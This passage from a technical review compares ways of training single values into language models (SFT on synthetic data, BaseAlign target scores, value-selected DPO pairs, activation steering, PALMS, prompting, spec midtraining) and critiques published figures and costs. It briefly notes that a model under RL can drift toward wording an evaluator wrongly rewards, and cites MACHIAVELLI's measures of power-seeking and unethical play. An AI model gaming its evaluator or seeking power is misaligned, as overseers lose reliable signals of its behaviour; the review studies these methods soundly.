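The selection criteria exclude some important values. Each value had to have an opposite, which ruled out principles such as refusing to help with biological weapons, because models generally decline to write the violating response. SFT does not use opposing responses, so a developer who wanted only the conversations could drop this requirement. Each trait also had to be visible in one exchange, which ruled out conduct that emerges over a long conversation or when a model operates software tools, including some of the behaviour that developers most want to control.

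GPT-5.6 Luna was instructed not to add qualifications such as "while still being compassionate" to the definitions unless the constitution required them. This suits an experiment on how single values interact, because a definition of honesty that mentions compassion would mix two values. But a product trained on examples based on these definitions might apply the value with too little restraint.

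A more general problem is that SFT passes on the generating model's other habits, such as long, cheerful answers, just as it passed on GPT-3.5's disclaimers. The final filter doesn't prevent this, because it only removes responses that fail to follow the definition.

Arora and colleagues say they use existing preference data partly because synthetic examples can pass on the values of the model that wrote them. Their approach only reduces this problem, because language models also wrote most of the responses in preference datasets. A direct remedy would be a control dataset in which the same generator answers the same prompts without steering. Differences between models trained on the two datasets would then come from the steering toward the value.

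### A numerical target profile

The fourth method uses target scores instead of stored example answers. The developer sets a target score for each value, and a second model, the value evaluator, scores each answer as the language model produces it. Reinforcement learning then moves the scores toward the targets.

BaseAlign, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, works this way with Schwartz's ten values. Developers can base its target on a survey of people or on their own judgement. One hand-written target sets achievement, security, conformity, benevolence and universalism at 1 and the other five values at 0, on a scale from −1 (opposes the value) to 1 (supports it).

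Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, extended BaseAlign to any list of values. The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{D}_p,\; r \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p)} \left[ \sum_{i} \left| x_i^* - M_E(p, r, v_i) \right| \right]$$

Here $p$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}_p$ and $r$ is the response from $\pi_\theta$, the model being trained. The evaluator $M_E$ scores the response on value $v_i$, and $x_i^*$ is the target score for that value. Suppose the target is 1.0 for security and 0 for power, and a response scores 0.6 and 0.3. Its distance from the target is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. PPO adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this distance on average.

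Ye and colleagues also replaced the hand-written target with one calculated from human preferences. For each value, they looked for the score that lies closest to the winning responses and furthest from the losing ones:

$$x_i^* = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{(p,\, r_w,\, r_l)} \Big[ \left| x - M_E(p, r_w, v_i) \right| - \left| x - M_E(p, r_l, v_i) \right| \Big]$$

The sum is over preference pairs, each with a winner $r_w$ and a loser $r_l$. The best $x$ is always one of the scores the evaluator gave, so a program can try them all. The target stopped changing after about 16,000 pairs.

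This formula can select a score far from the winners' average. In an example with only two pairs, one winner scores 0.2 on security against the loser's 0.1, and the other winner scores 0.9 against the loser's 0.8. The winners average 0.55, but the formula selects 0.9, where the sum is −0.2, compared with 0 at both 0.2 and 0.8, and +0.2 at 0.1.

The reason is the slope of the sum, which at any $x$ is twice the number of winners scoring below $x$ minus twice the number of losers scoring below $x$. If winners tend to score higher than losers across the whole scale, the slope is never positive and the best target is the highest score available. The target therefore captures the direction of people's preferences but loses most of the information about their strength, so a slight but consistent preference for security produces the same target as an overwhelming one.

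The published targets fit this pattern. For Schwartz's values, eight of the ten calculated scores are exactly 0 or 1, and the other two are within 0.1 of 0. Ye and colleagues also derived five values from measurements of 33 language models. The targets for these five are all at the ends of the scale, with −1 for risk-taking and 1 for social responsibility, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

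The calculated Schwartz target closely matches the hand-written one for eight of the values, but achievement falls from 1 to 0 and hedonism rises from 0 to 1. A developer using the calculated target would therefore train the model to express hedonism as strongly as benevolence, which few would choose deliberately, although Ye and colleagues describe the two targets as closely matched.

The evaluator is the other weak point. Ye and colleagues report that their evaluator agrees with psychologists' judgements about 90% of the time on values it had not seen in training. Reinforcement learning is more demanding of an evaluator than an ordinary accuracy test, because the model being trained can drift toward any wording that scores well, including wording the evaluator scores wrongly.

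The original BaseAlign ignored any value on which a response scored between −0.3 and 0.3, so an answer about cooking pasta was not penalized for leaving out security. Ye and colleagues removed this exemption and report better results. Without it, an answer that scores 0 on a value with a target of 1 is a full point off target, which rewards the model for bringing the value into answers where it is irrelevant.

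Calculating targets from overall preferences also makes targeted training less distinct from general training, because the values then come from the judges' preferences rather than the developer's choice. To train a single value with this method, a developer could set the other targets to the model's current average scores and change only the target for that value. This would resemble the baseline ratings in the survey method, except that the objective would also penalise ordinary variation between answers.

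## Which method moves the intended value most?

The most effective method depends on whether researchers measure the value in a model's moral judgements or in its writing. When Nie and colleagues trained models to rate one value as unimportant, SFT on survey ratings changed the models' moral judgements more than DPO or activation steering did. When Arora and colleagues trained models to show a trait in their writing, DPO had little effect on models that had already been through post-training, and an instruction in the system prompt had a much larger effect. Neither experiment includes a model trained on an equal amount of general preference data, so neither shows how much targeting the value contributes.

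### Ratings of unseen statements

In the survey experiment, SFT lowered the models' ratings of the target value on statements they had not seen in training. The average drop on the six-point scale was 2.26 points in Falcon3 7B, 2.39 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.57 in Qwen3 8B. Ratings of the nine other values changed by 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points respectively.

These averages cover ten adapters per model, one for each of Schwartz's values, and some values moved much more than others. Benevolence ratings fell by more than 3.5 points in Llama and Qwen3, while hedonism ratings fell by only 0.58 in Llama and 0.30 in Qwen3, and did not fall in Falcon3. The hedonism adapters had few training statements, and if hedonism ratings started low, they also had little room to fall.

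To get these results, a model has to recognise which value a new sentence expresses, but it still answers with a single digit, as in training. A model could learn to print 1 whenever a sentence sounds like conformity and otherwise behave as before, so Nie and colleagues also tested the models on a different task.

### From ratings to moral judgements

The new task came from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The possible verdicts are at fault, not at fault and neutral. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at the centre of the conflict. It also predicted the verdicts of someone strongly committed to that value and someone weakly committed to it.

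In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. The label names security as the relevant value and predicts that someone who puts security first would say the writer is not at fault, while someone who cares little about it would say the writer should have helped. Two people rated how reasonable 290 of these labels were on a five-point scale. The choice of value averaged 4.10 and the predicted verdicts averaged 4.38.

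The models did not write out their judgements. The researchers calculated the probability that each model gave to each of the three verdicts, then compared the value-trained model with the baseline-tuned control. Their measure, Probability Gain, is

$$\text{PG} = \Delta p_{\text{low}} - \Delta p_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\Delta p_{\text{low}}$ is the change in the probability of the verdict that fits a weak commitment to the value, $\Delta p_{\text{high}}$ is the change for the verdict that fits a strong commitment, and $\Delta p_{\text{other}}$ is the change for the remaining verdict. Since the training lowers the target value, a positive result means the model moved in the intended direction.

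Suppose the control gives "not at fault" a probability of 60% in the loan dispute, and training lowers this to 50%. Probability Gain adds the loss on one side to the gain on the other, so it is 10 + 10 = 20 if all ten points go to "at fault". If they all go to the neutral verdict, it is 10 + 5 = 15. A Probability Gain of 20 can therefore mean that only ten percentage points moved from one verdict to the other.

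The table gives the average Probability Gain, in percent, over 2,838 posts about seven values. The other three values had too few posts for a reliable result.

| Method | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |
| DPO | 1.13 | −3.59 | 0.29 |
| Steering, attention output | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Steering, layer output | −0.75 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

SFT had the largest effect in every model. Even so, Qwen3's 18.50 means only about nine percentage points of probability moved from one verdict to its opposite.

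Qwen3's lead over the other models also comes mostly from one value. Lowering security produced a Probability Gain of 60.66 in Qwen3, compared with 12.35 in Llama and 10.64 in Falcon3. Because security accounts for 500 of the posts, it makes up more than half of Qwen3's average. Without security, Qwen3 would average about 9.5 and Llama about 10.2.

Giving half credit for the remaining verdict is somewhat generous, since the midpoint between 1 and −1 is zero. When the researchers repeated the analysis with no credit for that verdict, the SFT averages over all ten values were 6.13, 9.74 and 18.93, close to the original averages.

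### How fair is the comparison with DPO?

The DPO in this experiment was also targeted, so its weak results aren't evidence about general preference training. The comparison with SFT is confounded too, because the two methods' training data treated the other nine values differently. The SFT data held their ratings at the baseline, whereas the DPO data rewarded statements that affirmed them, which could raise all nine while the target went down. Many of the disputes set one value against another, so raising the other values could have shifted judgements in either direction.

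The published survey ratings cover only the SFT models, so DPO's weak results have two possible explanations. DPO may not have changed the models' ratings, or it may have changed them without affecting the Reddit judgements. The paper also doesn't state the $\beta$ used for DPO, a setting that can greatly change the size of the effect.

DPO also moved some values more than its averages show. In Qwen3, lowering universalism with DPO gave a Probability Gain of 8.25. In Llama, lowering self-direction gave −6.89 with DPO and 25.62 with SFT.

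Activation steering adds a direction to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. To find the direction, the researchers ran each model on pairs of statements and subtracted the average activations for the affirming statements from those for the opposing ones. They tried adding the direction in two places: the output of the attention step, where the model combines information from different words, and the output of a whole layer.

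For each value, the researchers picked the layer where steering changed survey answers most, then used the same layer for the Reddit test. Good performance on the survey did not carry over to Reddit. Steering against security in Qwen3 gave a Probability Gain of 8.10 at the attention output, but steering against achievement in Llama gave −15.75 at the layer output. The researchers describe searching for the best layer but not the best steering strength, so stronger or weaker steering might have worked better.

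### Where survey training fails to transfer

Conformity is the clearest failure. SFT lowered its survey ratings by 1.88 to 3.13 points, yet the Probability Gain was negative in all three models (−3.58 in Falcon3, −2.39 in Llama and −3.04 in Qwen3). If the scoring gives no credit for the remaining verdict, Falcon3 shows a gain of 1.69, but Llama and Qwen3 stay below zero.

Rewording the conformity statements as actions raised the Probability Gain to 3.55 in Falcon3, 2.81 in Llama and 2.03 in Qwen3, which are still small effects. The opposite change could do more harm. Rewording the universalism statements as passive states lowered Qwen3's gain from 14.55 to −11.76.

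Raising a value also worked less well than lowering it. When the researchers trained models to give the target value a 6, judgements moved in the intended direction by an average of 0.61 in Falcon3, 3.61 in Llama and 2.11 in Qwen3. Lowering values moved them by 5.02, 10.54 and 18.33 on the same posts. Nie and colleagues suggest that the models' high baseline ratings are one likely cause.

The pattern did not hold for every value. In Qwen3, raising self-direction moved judgements by 11.89, more than lowering it did (8.72). Trying to raise security moved them by 2.49 in the wrong direction, although lowering it produced the largest effect in the study. Developers more often want to strengthen a value than to suppress one, and the evidence that the survey method can do this is much weaker than its headline figures suggest.

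The researchers also tested some of the models on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games. At each step the model reads a scene and picks a numbered action. Its instructions are to complete as many achievements and collect as many points as it can. The benchmark also records how much power the player's character gains and how often it behaves unethically.

Lowering the achievement value reduced game scores in all three models compared with the baseline-tuned control, by 7.30 in Qwen3, 3.08 in Llama and 9.55 in Falcon3. Ethical violations also fell slightly in all three. The lower scores are consistent with less emphasis on winning points, but they could also come from poorer play.

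Lowering models' ratings of power had mixed effects. The score for power gained in the games rose by 5.45 in Llama, fell by 1.69 in Falcon3 and stayed the same in Qwen3. Violations rose in Llama and fell in the other two. Nie and colleagues note that their statements about power mostly describe legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the benchmark measures power-seeking and the harm it causes. Training a model to rate legitimate power lower may therefore not make it seek power less in the games.

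### Prompting against training

Arora and colleagues tested whether a trained model shows the target value when it writes freely. They gave each model 6,360 requests for pieces such as an essay or a bad rap about 212 political topics, including environmental sustainability and cryptocurrency regulation. Each request framed its topic positively, negatively or neutrally. They then used their labelling model to list the values in each response.

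The study compared four conditions: the original model, the original model with a system prompt telling it to express the target value, a model trained with DPO on pairs selected for that value, and the trained model with the same system prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | DPO only | Prompt and DPO |
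|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 3.0 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B, SFT | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B, instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

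In the five models that had already been through SFT or further post-training, DPO alone raised expression of the target value by only 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points. The system prompt alone raised it by 13 to 51 points. Using both gave the highest figure for every model, but DPO added only about 3 to 6 points over the prompt alone.

In the base models, however, which had only been pretrained, the system prompt alone had little effect, and DPO alone raised expression by 3.5 to 8.9 points. Together, the two raised it by 17 to 26 points, much more than the sum of their separate effects. Base models have not learned to follow instructions, and the preference pairs probably taught them to do so as well as teaching them the value, which allowed the system prompt to work.

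The measure may favour prompting. The system prompt told the model to express the value explicitly, and the labelling model can easily detect honesty when a response mentions it. It may miss the change in a model that has become more honest without saying so. Political essays also give a model few chances to show some of the 15 values, such as discretion, so a low figure here doesn't mean that DPO would have little effect in every setting.

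For a developer who already has a post-trained model, the results still suggest trying a system prompt before paying for training. A prompt can't replace training when users of an open model control the system prompt, or when the value has to hold without any instruction.

### Why did DPO work so much better in *Value Drifts*?

Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO could raise the probability of a stance by as much as 0.85, so the algorithm itself can move a value a long way. They trained on synthetic pairs of responses with opposite stances and tested the models on the same topics. Arora and colleagues selected their pairs from general datasets, so the two responses could differ in many other ways, and they tested the models on new topics.

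The training settings also differed. Arora and colleagues trained a small adapter of rank 4 instead of every parameter, and used half the learning rate. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Arora and colleagues did vary $\beta$, which limits how far DPO moves a model from its frozen reference. They used 0.1 for their main results, but also trained models at 0.01, 0.3 and 0.9. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the target value with the system prompt and DPO combined, averaged over the eight models.

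| Target value | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 82 | 47 | 43 | 39 |
| Creativity | 51 | 22 | 13 | 10 |
| Privacy | 50 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Justice | 59 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Empathy | 69 | 71 | 63 | 57 |
| Deception | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Average of all 15 values | 40 | 21 | 19 | 18 |

Most of the change comes between 0.01 and 0.1. Expression of fairness, creativity and privacy drops sharply in that range, while justice and empathy change less. Political topics already lead a model to write about justice, and the system prompt also encourages it, so the training may have had little left to add. Deception goes slightly against the trend, perhaps because the models' earlier safety training counteracted it.

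At $\beta = 0.1$, the 15 values average 21% in this table but 34% in the last column of the previous table, although both should describe the same models in the same condition. The levels in this table may therefore be unreliable, but the mismatch doesn't affect the direction of the trend.

The researchers did not publish results for DPO alone at $\beta = 0.01$, so the finding that DPO barely changes a post-trained model applies to $\beta = 0.1$. A lower $\beta$ might produce a much larger gain, but it would also let the model move further from the reference model in other respects.

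Changing the preference algorithm seems to have mattered less. Arora and colleagues retrained the Mistral instruct model with ORPO, a method that needs no reference model. For each target value, they compared how often different values appeared in the responses of the ORPO and DPO models, and the correlation averaged 0.95. The two methods therefore produced a similar mix of values, but they may not have moved the target value equally far, because two models can express the same common values and still differ on the target.

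### BaseAlign, helpfulness and harmlessness

BaseAlign and its extension train a model toward target scores for several values at once. In their main results, Ye and colleagues compared three versions of BaseAlign with one another, but not with general preference training. Those results therefore don't show whether training toward target scores produces more helpful and harmless answers than learning from people's preferences directly.

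| Values used as the target | Evaluator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten values (original BaseAlign results) | Built for Schwartz's values | −1.52 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz's ten values | Accepts any value | −1.40 | 2.13 |
| Five values derived from language models | Accepts any value | −1.26 | 2.16 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions that share an evaluator. Replacing Schwartz's ten values with the five derived from language models raised the helpfulness score by 0.03 and the harmlessness score by 0.14. The researchers report no margin of error for these figures, and a difference of 0.03 could easily be noise.

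The change in harmlessness may not have been an improvement. Ye and colleagues say the five-value version had "the lowest harmlessness", but its score of −1.26 is the highest of the three. The wording is most likely a mistake, since they present the result as a success. But if lower scores meant safer answers, the five-value version would have done worst.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also aren't measures of on-target gain. A model could match its target score for security exactly and still give unhelpful answers. A fuller test would measure how close each version came to its target values and include a model trained with ordinary RLHF on the same prompts.

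### The missing comparison

The most direct test of targeting would be to train one copy of a model on pairs selected for a value and another copy on the same number of pairs drawn at random from the same datasets, using the same algorithm and settings. A limited search found no study that reports this comparison.

The lack of a comparison with general preference training matters most for the base models in Arora and colleagues' experiment. DPO alone raised expression of the target value from 1.4% to 8.8% in the Llama base model. But base models often don't answer requests properly, so training on almost any set of good chatbot responses could make their answers more coherent, and coherent answers are more likely to show recognisable values of every kind.

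The best available evidence for targeting is still Bhatia and colleagues' finding that pairs with opposite stances had a stronger effect than general preference pairs. The general dataset had more than six times as many pairs, so a shortage of data can't explain its weaker effect, although the difference in topics might explain part of it.

Liu and colleagues' data would support a closer test. They used a language model, Qwen3.6 27B, to estimate which response, if either, a judge devoted to a given value would prefer. Their 49 training sets are the same size, so in a test of any one value, the models trained toward the other 48 could serve as the missing control. If the honesty-trained model gained much more honesty than those models did on average, the selection of pairs would probably be the reason. The control would be imperfect because some of the other values overlap with honesty.

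Selecting preference pairs for a particular style can have a large effect. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) fine-tuned models on groups of examples that each reflected one kind of preference. Training on the "concise" group shortened responses by 60%, which a random sample of preference data would be unlikely to do. The researchers thought their method was less suitable for preferences such as accuracy, because adapters learn style more reliably than facts. A value such as honesty involves both style and facts, so the result for conciseness may not carry over.

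Arora and colleagues' honesty data could settle the question for one value. A developer could train one copy of a model on their 31,483 honesty pairs and another on 31,483 random pairs, then compare the two. Training a third copy on the honesty pairs with their original labels would show how much of the gain depends on swapping labels. Training a fourth on random pairs with 55% of the labels swapped would show the effect of swapping alone.

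## How much data and computing does each approach need?

A developer can train a model toward one value with a few thousand examples, and an early experiment changed a model's answers on eight topics using 80 examples. General preference training usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but the developer does it once, however many values it affects. The number of values the developer wants to train separately therefore largely determines which approach needs less data and computing.

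### The 80 examples of PALMS

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison tested whether a small hand-written dataset could change the values expressed by OpenAI's GPT-3, which had only been pretrained at the time. They wrote a position on each of eight sensitive topics, including health, relationships and terrorism. Their position on human characteristics, for example, was that beauty and likeability are subjective.

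The researchers then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each one in 40 to 340 words. Only ten questions targeted topics on which the model had done badly. The other 70 covered subjects such as history, science and government policy. The researchers edited the answers where necessary to fit their positions, so the data promoted a set of positions rather than a single value.

They fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, going through the examples twice. For all but the smallest model, this took only 40 updates. They also trained a control copy of each model on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, with lengths drawn from the same distribution as the answers' lengths.

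Three people rated each test answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had produced it. For the largest model, the average over the eight topics rose from 2.88 to 3.92. The gain was largest for human characteristics (2.55 to 4.35) and smallest for terrorism (3.26 to 3.47). When asked who the most beautiful person is, the original model described an old man with grandchildren, while the trained model answered that it depends on who is asked. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training data.

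The ratings of the trained models rose with model size, and most scores on capability tests stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Solaiman and Dennison suggested that larger models would need fewer examples for the same change. But they used the same 80 examples for every model size, so they showed that the same data had a larger effect on larger models and didn't directly test whether those models needed fewer examples.

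The control also has a weakness, because its passages were ordinary prose while the test and the 80 examples used questions and answers. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from learning to answer questions. Good writing alone had some effect, since the control models' toxicity scores fell between those of the original and trained models. A better control would have used the same 80 questions with equally well-written answers that ignored the positions.

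Developers now usually start from a model that already answers questions, which removes that part of the gain. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, training raised expression of the target value much less in post-trained models than in base models, even with hundreds or thousands of pairs. The PALMS result is good evidence that a few examples can change a large pretrained model, but not that 80 examples would be enough for a current chatbot. Language models also now do most of the writing and judging that people did for PALMS.

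### Present budgets

| Study or dataset | Training data | What it covers | Who wrote or labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison | 80 answers | Positions on eight topics | A professional writer |
| Nie and colleagues | 594 statements, expanded to 16,000 prompts | One value per copy of the data | A language model wrote the statements |
| Arora and colleagues | 637 to 66,509 pairs | One value | A language model selected existing pairs |
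| Liu and colleagues, DPO | 4,000 pairs | One value | A language model selected existing pairs |
| Liu and colleagues, SFT | 5,000 conversations before filtering | One value | A language model |
| Bhatia and colleagues, synthetic pairs | 9,453 pairs | Stances on 11 topics | A language model |
| UltraFeedback, as Bhatia and colleagues used it | 60,908 pairs | General preferences | GPT-4 supplied the labels |
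| HH-RLHF, as Bhatia and colleagues used it | 60,908 pairs | General preferences | People supplied the labels |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 prompts with ranked outputs | General preferences | Hired labelers |
| *Jais 2* | Over 200,000 pairs | General preferences | A language model supplied the labels |

The counts are only a rough guide to how much data and computing each approach needs, because the items differ so much in length. The answer in one of Nie and colleagues' examples is a single digit, while an answer in the PALMS data can be up to 340 words long. A preference pair contains two full responses.

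Filtered datasets also rely on work that someone else has already paid for, so a developer whose chosen value is rare in public data would have to pay for new examples. Training on documents that explain the value might reduce the number of examples needed, as the next section discusses.

### Where the costs fall

Human work has shifted from writing examples to checking them. Arora and colleagues collected 4,500 human annotations to check datasets containing 212,084 pairs. In PALMS, checking already took more work than writing. Each model answered 40 test questions three times, and three people rated every answer, for a total of 360 ratings per model. Rating the original, control and trained versions of all eight model sizes would take 8,640 ratings, or more than 100 per training example.

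Extending machine labelling to more values takes little extra computing if the labeller lists every value it finds. Arora and colleagues ran their labelling model over the source datasets only once to select pairs for all 15 values, and the same labels could be used to select pairs for a sixteenth. With synthetic conversations, each added value needs its own prompts and responses.

Arora and colleagues report that training 15 value models took about three days on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs), which is about 576 GPU-hours in total, or 38 per value. Each model went through its pairs five times, and processing a pair once took about two seconds on one GPU. If time is proportional to the number of pairs, the empathy model took about 180 GPU-hours and the violence model less than two.

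At the same rate, five passes over 60,908 general preference pairs would take about 165 GPU-hours. Training toward one value would therefore take about a quarter as much computing as this modest general run, and training toward five values separately would take more than the general run. The estimate assumes the same model and similar response lengths, and it doesn't show how much computing each approach needs to produce the same gain in a value.

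The training algorithm also affects how much computing is needed. SFT processes one response per example, while DPO processes two and also needs each response's probability under the reference model. Reinforcement learning usually needs even more computing, because the model must generate new responses during training and a second model must score them.

A developer also has to find good settings. Arora and colleagues tried four settings of $\beta$ on eight starting models and 15 target values, for a total of 480 training runs. If the three days cover all 15 target values for one starting model at one setting, the 480 runs would take about 96 days on the same eight GPUs.

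Testing can need more text than training. The researchers used 6,360 responses to test one value in one model, more than the number of training pairs for six of the 15 values. Comparing the original model with training, a system prompt, and both together takes 25,440 responses per value, not counting tests of safety or general ability.

### Does more data mean more effect?

At $\beta = 0.1$, justice appeared in 50% of responses after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in only 14% after training on 15,758. (The figure of over 150,000 for curiosity in the paper's text is almost certainly a slip, since the same text gives about 66,000 as the size of the largest dataset.)

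The system prompt and the political topics also affected these percentages, so they don't show how much the training achieved. The rise in expression at a lower $\beta$, which lets training change the model more, is a somewhat better guide. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the target value, averaged over the eight models.

| Target value | Training pairs | β = 0.9 | β = 0.01 | Increase in points |
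|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 57 | 69 | 12 |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 16 | 59 | 43 |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 8 | 25 | 17 |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 39 | 82 | 43 |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Open-mindedness | 5,826 | 16 | 55 | 39 |
| Justice | 3,590 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Discretion | 2,628 | 5 | 28 | 23 |

On this measure, curiosity gained more than justice. But open-mindedness gained more than twice as much as curiosity with about a third of the data, and empathy gained little despite having the largest dataset. Across all 15 values, the rank correlation between the number of pairs and the increase is about 0.54, where 1 means that more data always went with a larger increase. The correlation falls to about 0.30 without deception and violence. Those two values had the smallest datasets, and the models' safety training probably opposed them.

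Label quality explains part of the pattern. Human annotators confirmed curiosity in 54% of the sampled responses and justice in 79%. If those rates hold for the full datasets, curiosity had about three times as many correctly labeled examples as justice, although it had more than four times as many examples in total.

Training may also have little effect below some minimum dataset size. When Arora and colleagues combined training with a system prompt in the base models, the target value became the most common one in the responses for every dataset except violence, which had only 637 pairs. They suggest the small dataset was the cause. Deception, with 1,780 pairs, did become the most common value.

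These results don't isolate the effect of data size, because the datasets concern different values and every model was trained for five passes over its data. The empathy model therefore processed about a hundred times as many training examples as the violence model, and its examples were more varied. A proper test would be to train a model toward honesty on 500, 2,000, 8,000 and all 31,483 pairs, with the same number of updates each time.

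The content of the examples seems to matter more than their number. Bhatia and colleagues' pairs of opposed answers moved a model's stances much further than a general dataset more than six times the size. In PALMS, the control models were trained on more examples than the value-trained ones and improved less. Both comparisons also changed the subject or format of the examples, so neither measures exactly how much data careful selection saves.

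### The cost of training many values

Training a separate adapter for each value multiplies the number of training runs. Liu and colleagues trained four base models toward 49 values with two algorithms, which comes to 392 runs. Adapters take up little storage, so repeating the work for each new base model is the larger burden. A developer can reuse the preference pairs and conversations but normally has to train and test the adapters again.

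As the number of values grows, testing can grow faster than training, because each adapter may also change the other values. Scoring 15 adapters on 15 values gives 225 results, and scoring 49 adapters on 49 values gives 2,401. A labelling model that lists every value in a response reduces the work, because each adapter then needs only one set of responses. Tests that set two values against each other take more work, because 49 values form 1,176 pairs.

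A general preference run produces one model, so the developer needs only one set of tests. It also teaches the model to follow instructions and give useful answers, so most developers would do one anyway. For them, targeted training adds to the data, computing and testing they already need. A developer who wants several values in the same product could reduce this extra work by training toward a target profile, as in BaseAlign, instead of training each value separately.

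### Trying cheaper methods first

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers start with the method that needs the fewest resources and stop at the first one that moves the value far enough. They would try a prompt first, then step-by-step reasoning, then SFT or DPO, and finally continued pretraining on selected text. The paper bases its threshold for a sufficient shift on how much average values differ between countries in the World Values Survey.

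To predict which method each value needs, they asked models 242 survey questions in 625 contexts. The contexts combined four kinds of pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. For each kind of pressure, they modelled the size of the shift in a value as

$$|\Delta v| \approx |\chi|\,p - \gamma p^2$$

where $p$ is the strength of the pressure from 0 to 1, $\chi$ measures how strongly the value responds to mild pressure, and $\gamma$ measures how far the response levels off as the pressure grows. This diagnosis takes 151,250 queries per model. A developer interested in one value could write a few prompts and test them for much less.

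The researchers tested their predictions for Schwartz's ten values in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, using a different dataset. They correctly predicted the least resource-intensive method that would work in 14 of the 20 cases. All 12 predictions that a prompt would be enough were correct, but only two of the other eight were. A prompt was enough in 17 cases, so a developer who skipped the diagnosis and always predicted a prompt would have been right more often.

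Step-by-step reasoning moved the value less than a prompt did in all 20 cases, so it never succeeded where a prompt had failed. The test also measured only the size of a shift, not its direction, so a method could pass by moving a value the wrong way.

The evidence is weaker for the methods that need more data and computing. The validation results cover prompts, reasoning and DPO, but not SFT or continued pretraining. All 20 DPO figures are identical to those in the original diagnosis, so they don't look like an independent check.

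Tradition in Qwen was the only case predicted to need continued pretraining. Zhang and colleagues count the prediction as correct because the methods they tested that need less computing again fell short. But SFT had shifted that value by 0.227 in the original diagnosis, and in the validation they accepted a shift of 0.215 from prompting for another value. By that standard SFT would have been enough for tradition, so the experiment doesn't show that any value needs continued pretraining.

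Starting with a prompt still makes sense, as Arora and colleagues found that prompts worked better than training alone in post-trained models. Prompting avoids training costs but adds running costs, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as free. A 100-token instruction sent with ten million requests adds a billion tokens to process, although storing and reusing the processed instruction can reduce the expense. Step-by-step reasoning also makes every answer longer. A developer who merges an adapter into the model's weights pays nothing extra per request, so training may be cheaper in the long run for a heavily used service.

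## Does teaching the reasons for a value reduce the data needed?

Explaining a value to a model can greatly reduce the number of fine-tuning examples it needs. But the explanations are also training data, so the total amount of data may not fall. If a developer can write examples in which the value clearly decides the answer, a couple of hundred can work as well as millions of tokens of explanation.

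### The cheese experiment

Model spec midtraining adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The developer first writes a specification, or spec, that describes how the model should behave and why. A language model then generates a large, varied set of documents discussing the spec, and the developer trains the pretrained model on them in the same way as in pretraining. The developer then fine-tunes the model on example conversations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) proposed the method in *Model Spec Midtraining* because example conversations often fit several reasons for the behaviour they show.

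They demonstrated this with chats that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone who values affordable things might have these preferences, but so might someone who values American things, or someone who just likes cream cheese. The researchers wrote one spec about valuing affordability and another about valuing American things, and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

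The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Neither subject appeared in the cheese chats.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of what happened. For two values $A$ and $B$ and fine-tuning data $D$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

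The cheese chats are about equally likely under either value, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and the chats barely change the odds. The second ratio is the odds before the chats, which the documents set. This comparison suggests that documents should matter most when the examples are ambiguous, and much less once some examples favour one value, although training a neural network isn't literally Bayesian updating.

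### Do the documents change what fine-tuning teaches?

A simpler explanation for the cheese result is that documents about American values might make a model more pro-American even without fine-tuning on the cheese chats. In that case, the documents are just more training data for the value and don't make the fine-tuning examples more effective.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to separate the two explanations in six models. They trained each model with and without the documents, and with and without the cheese chats, then measured how strongly it showed the value. Their test asks whether the combination achieves more than the sum of its parts:

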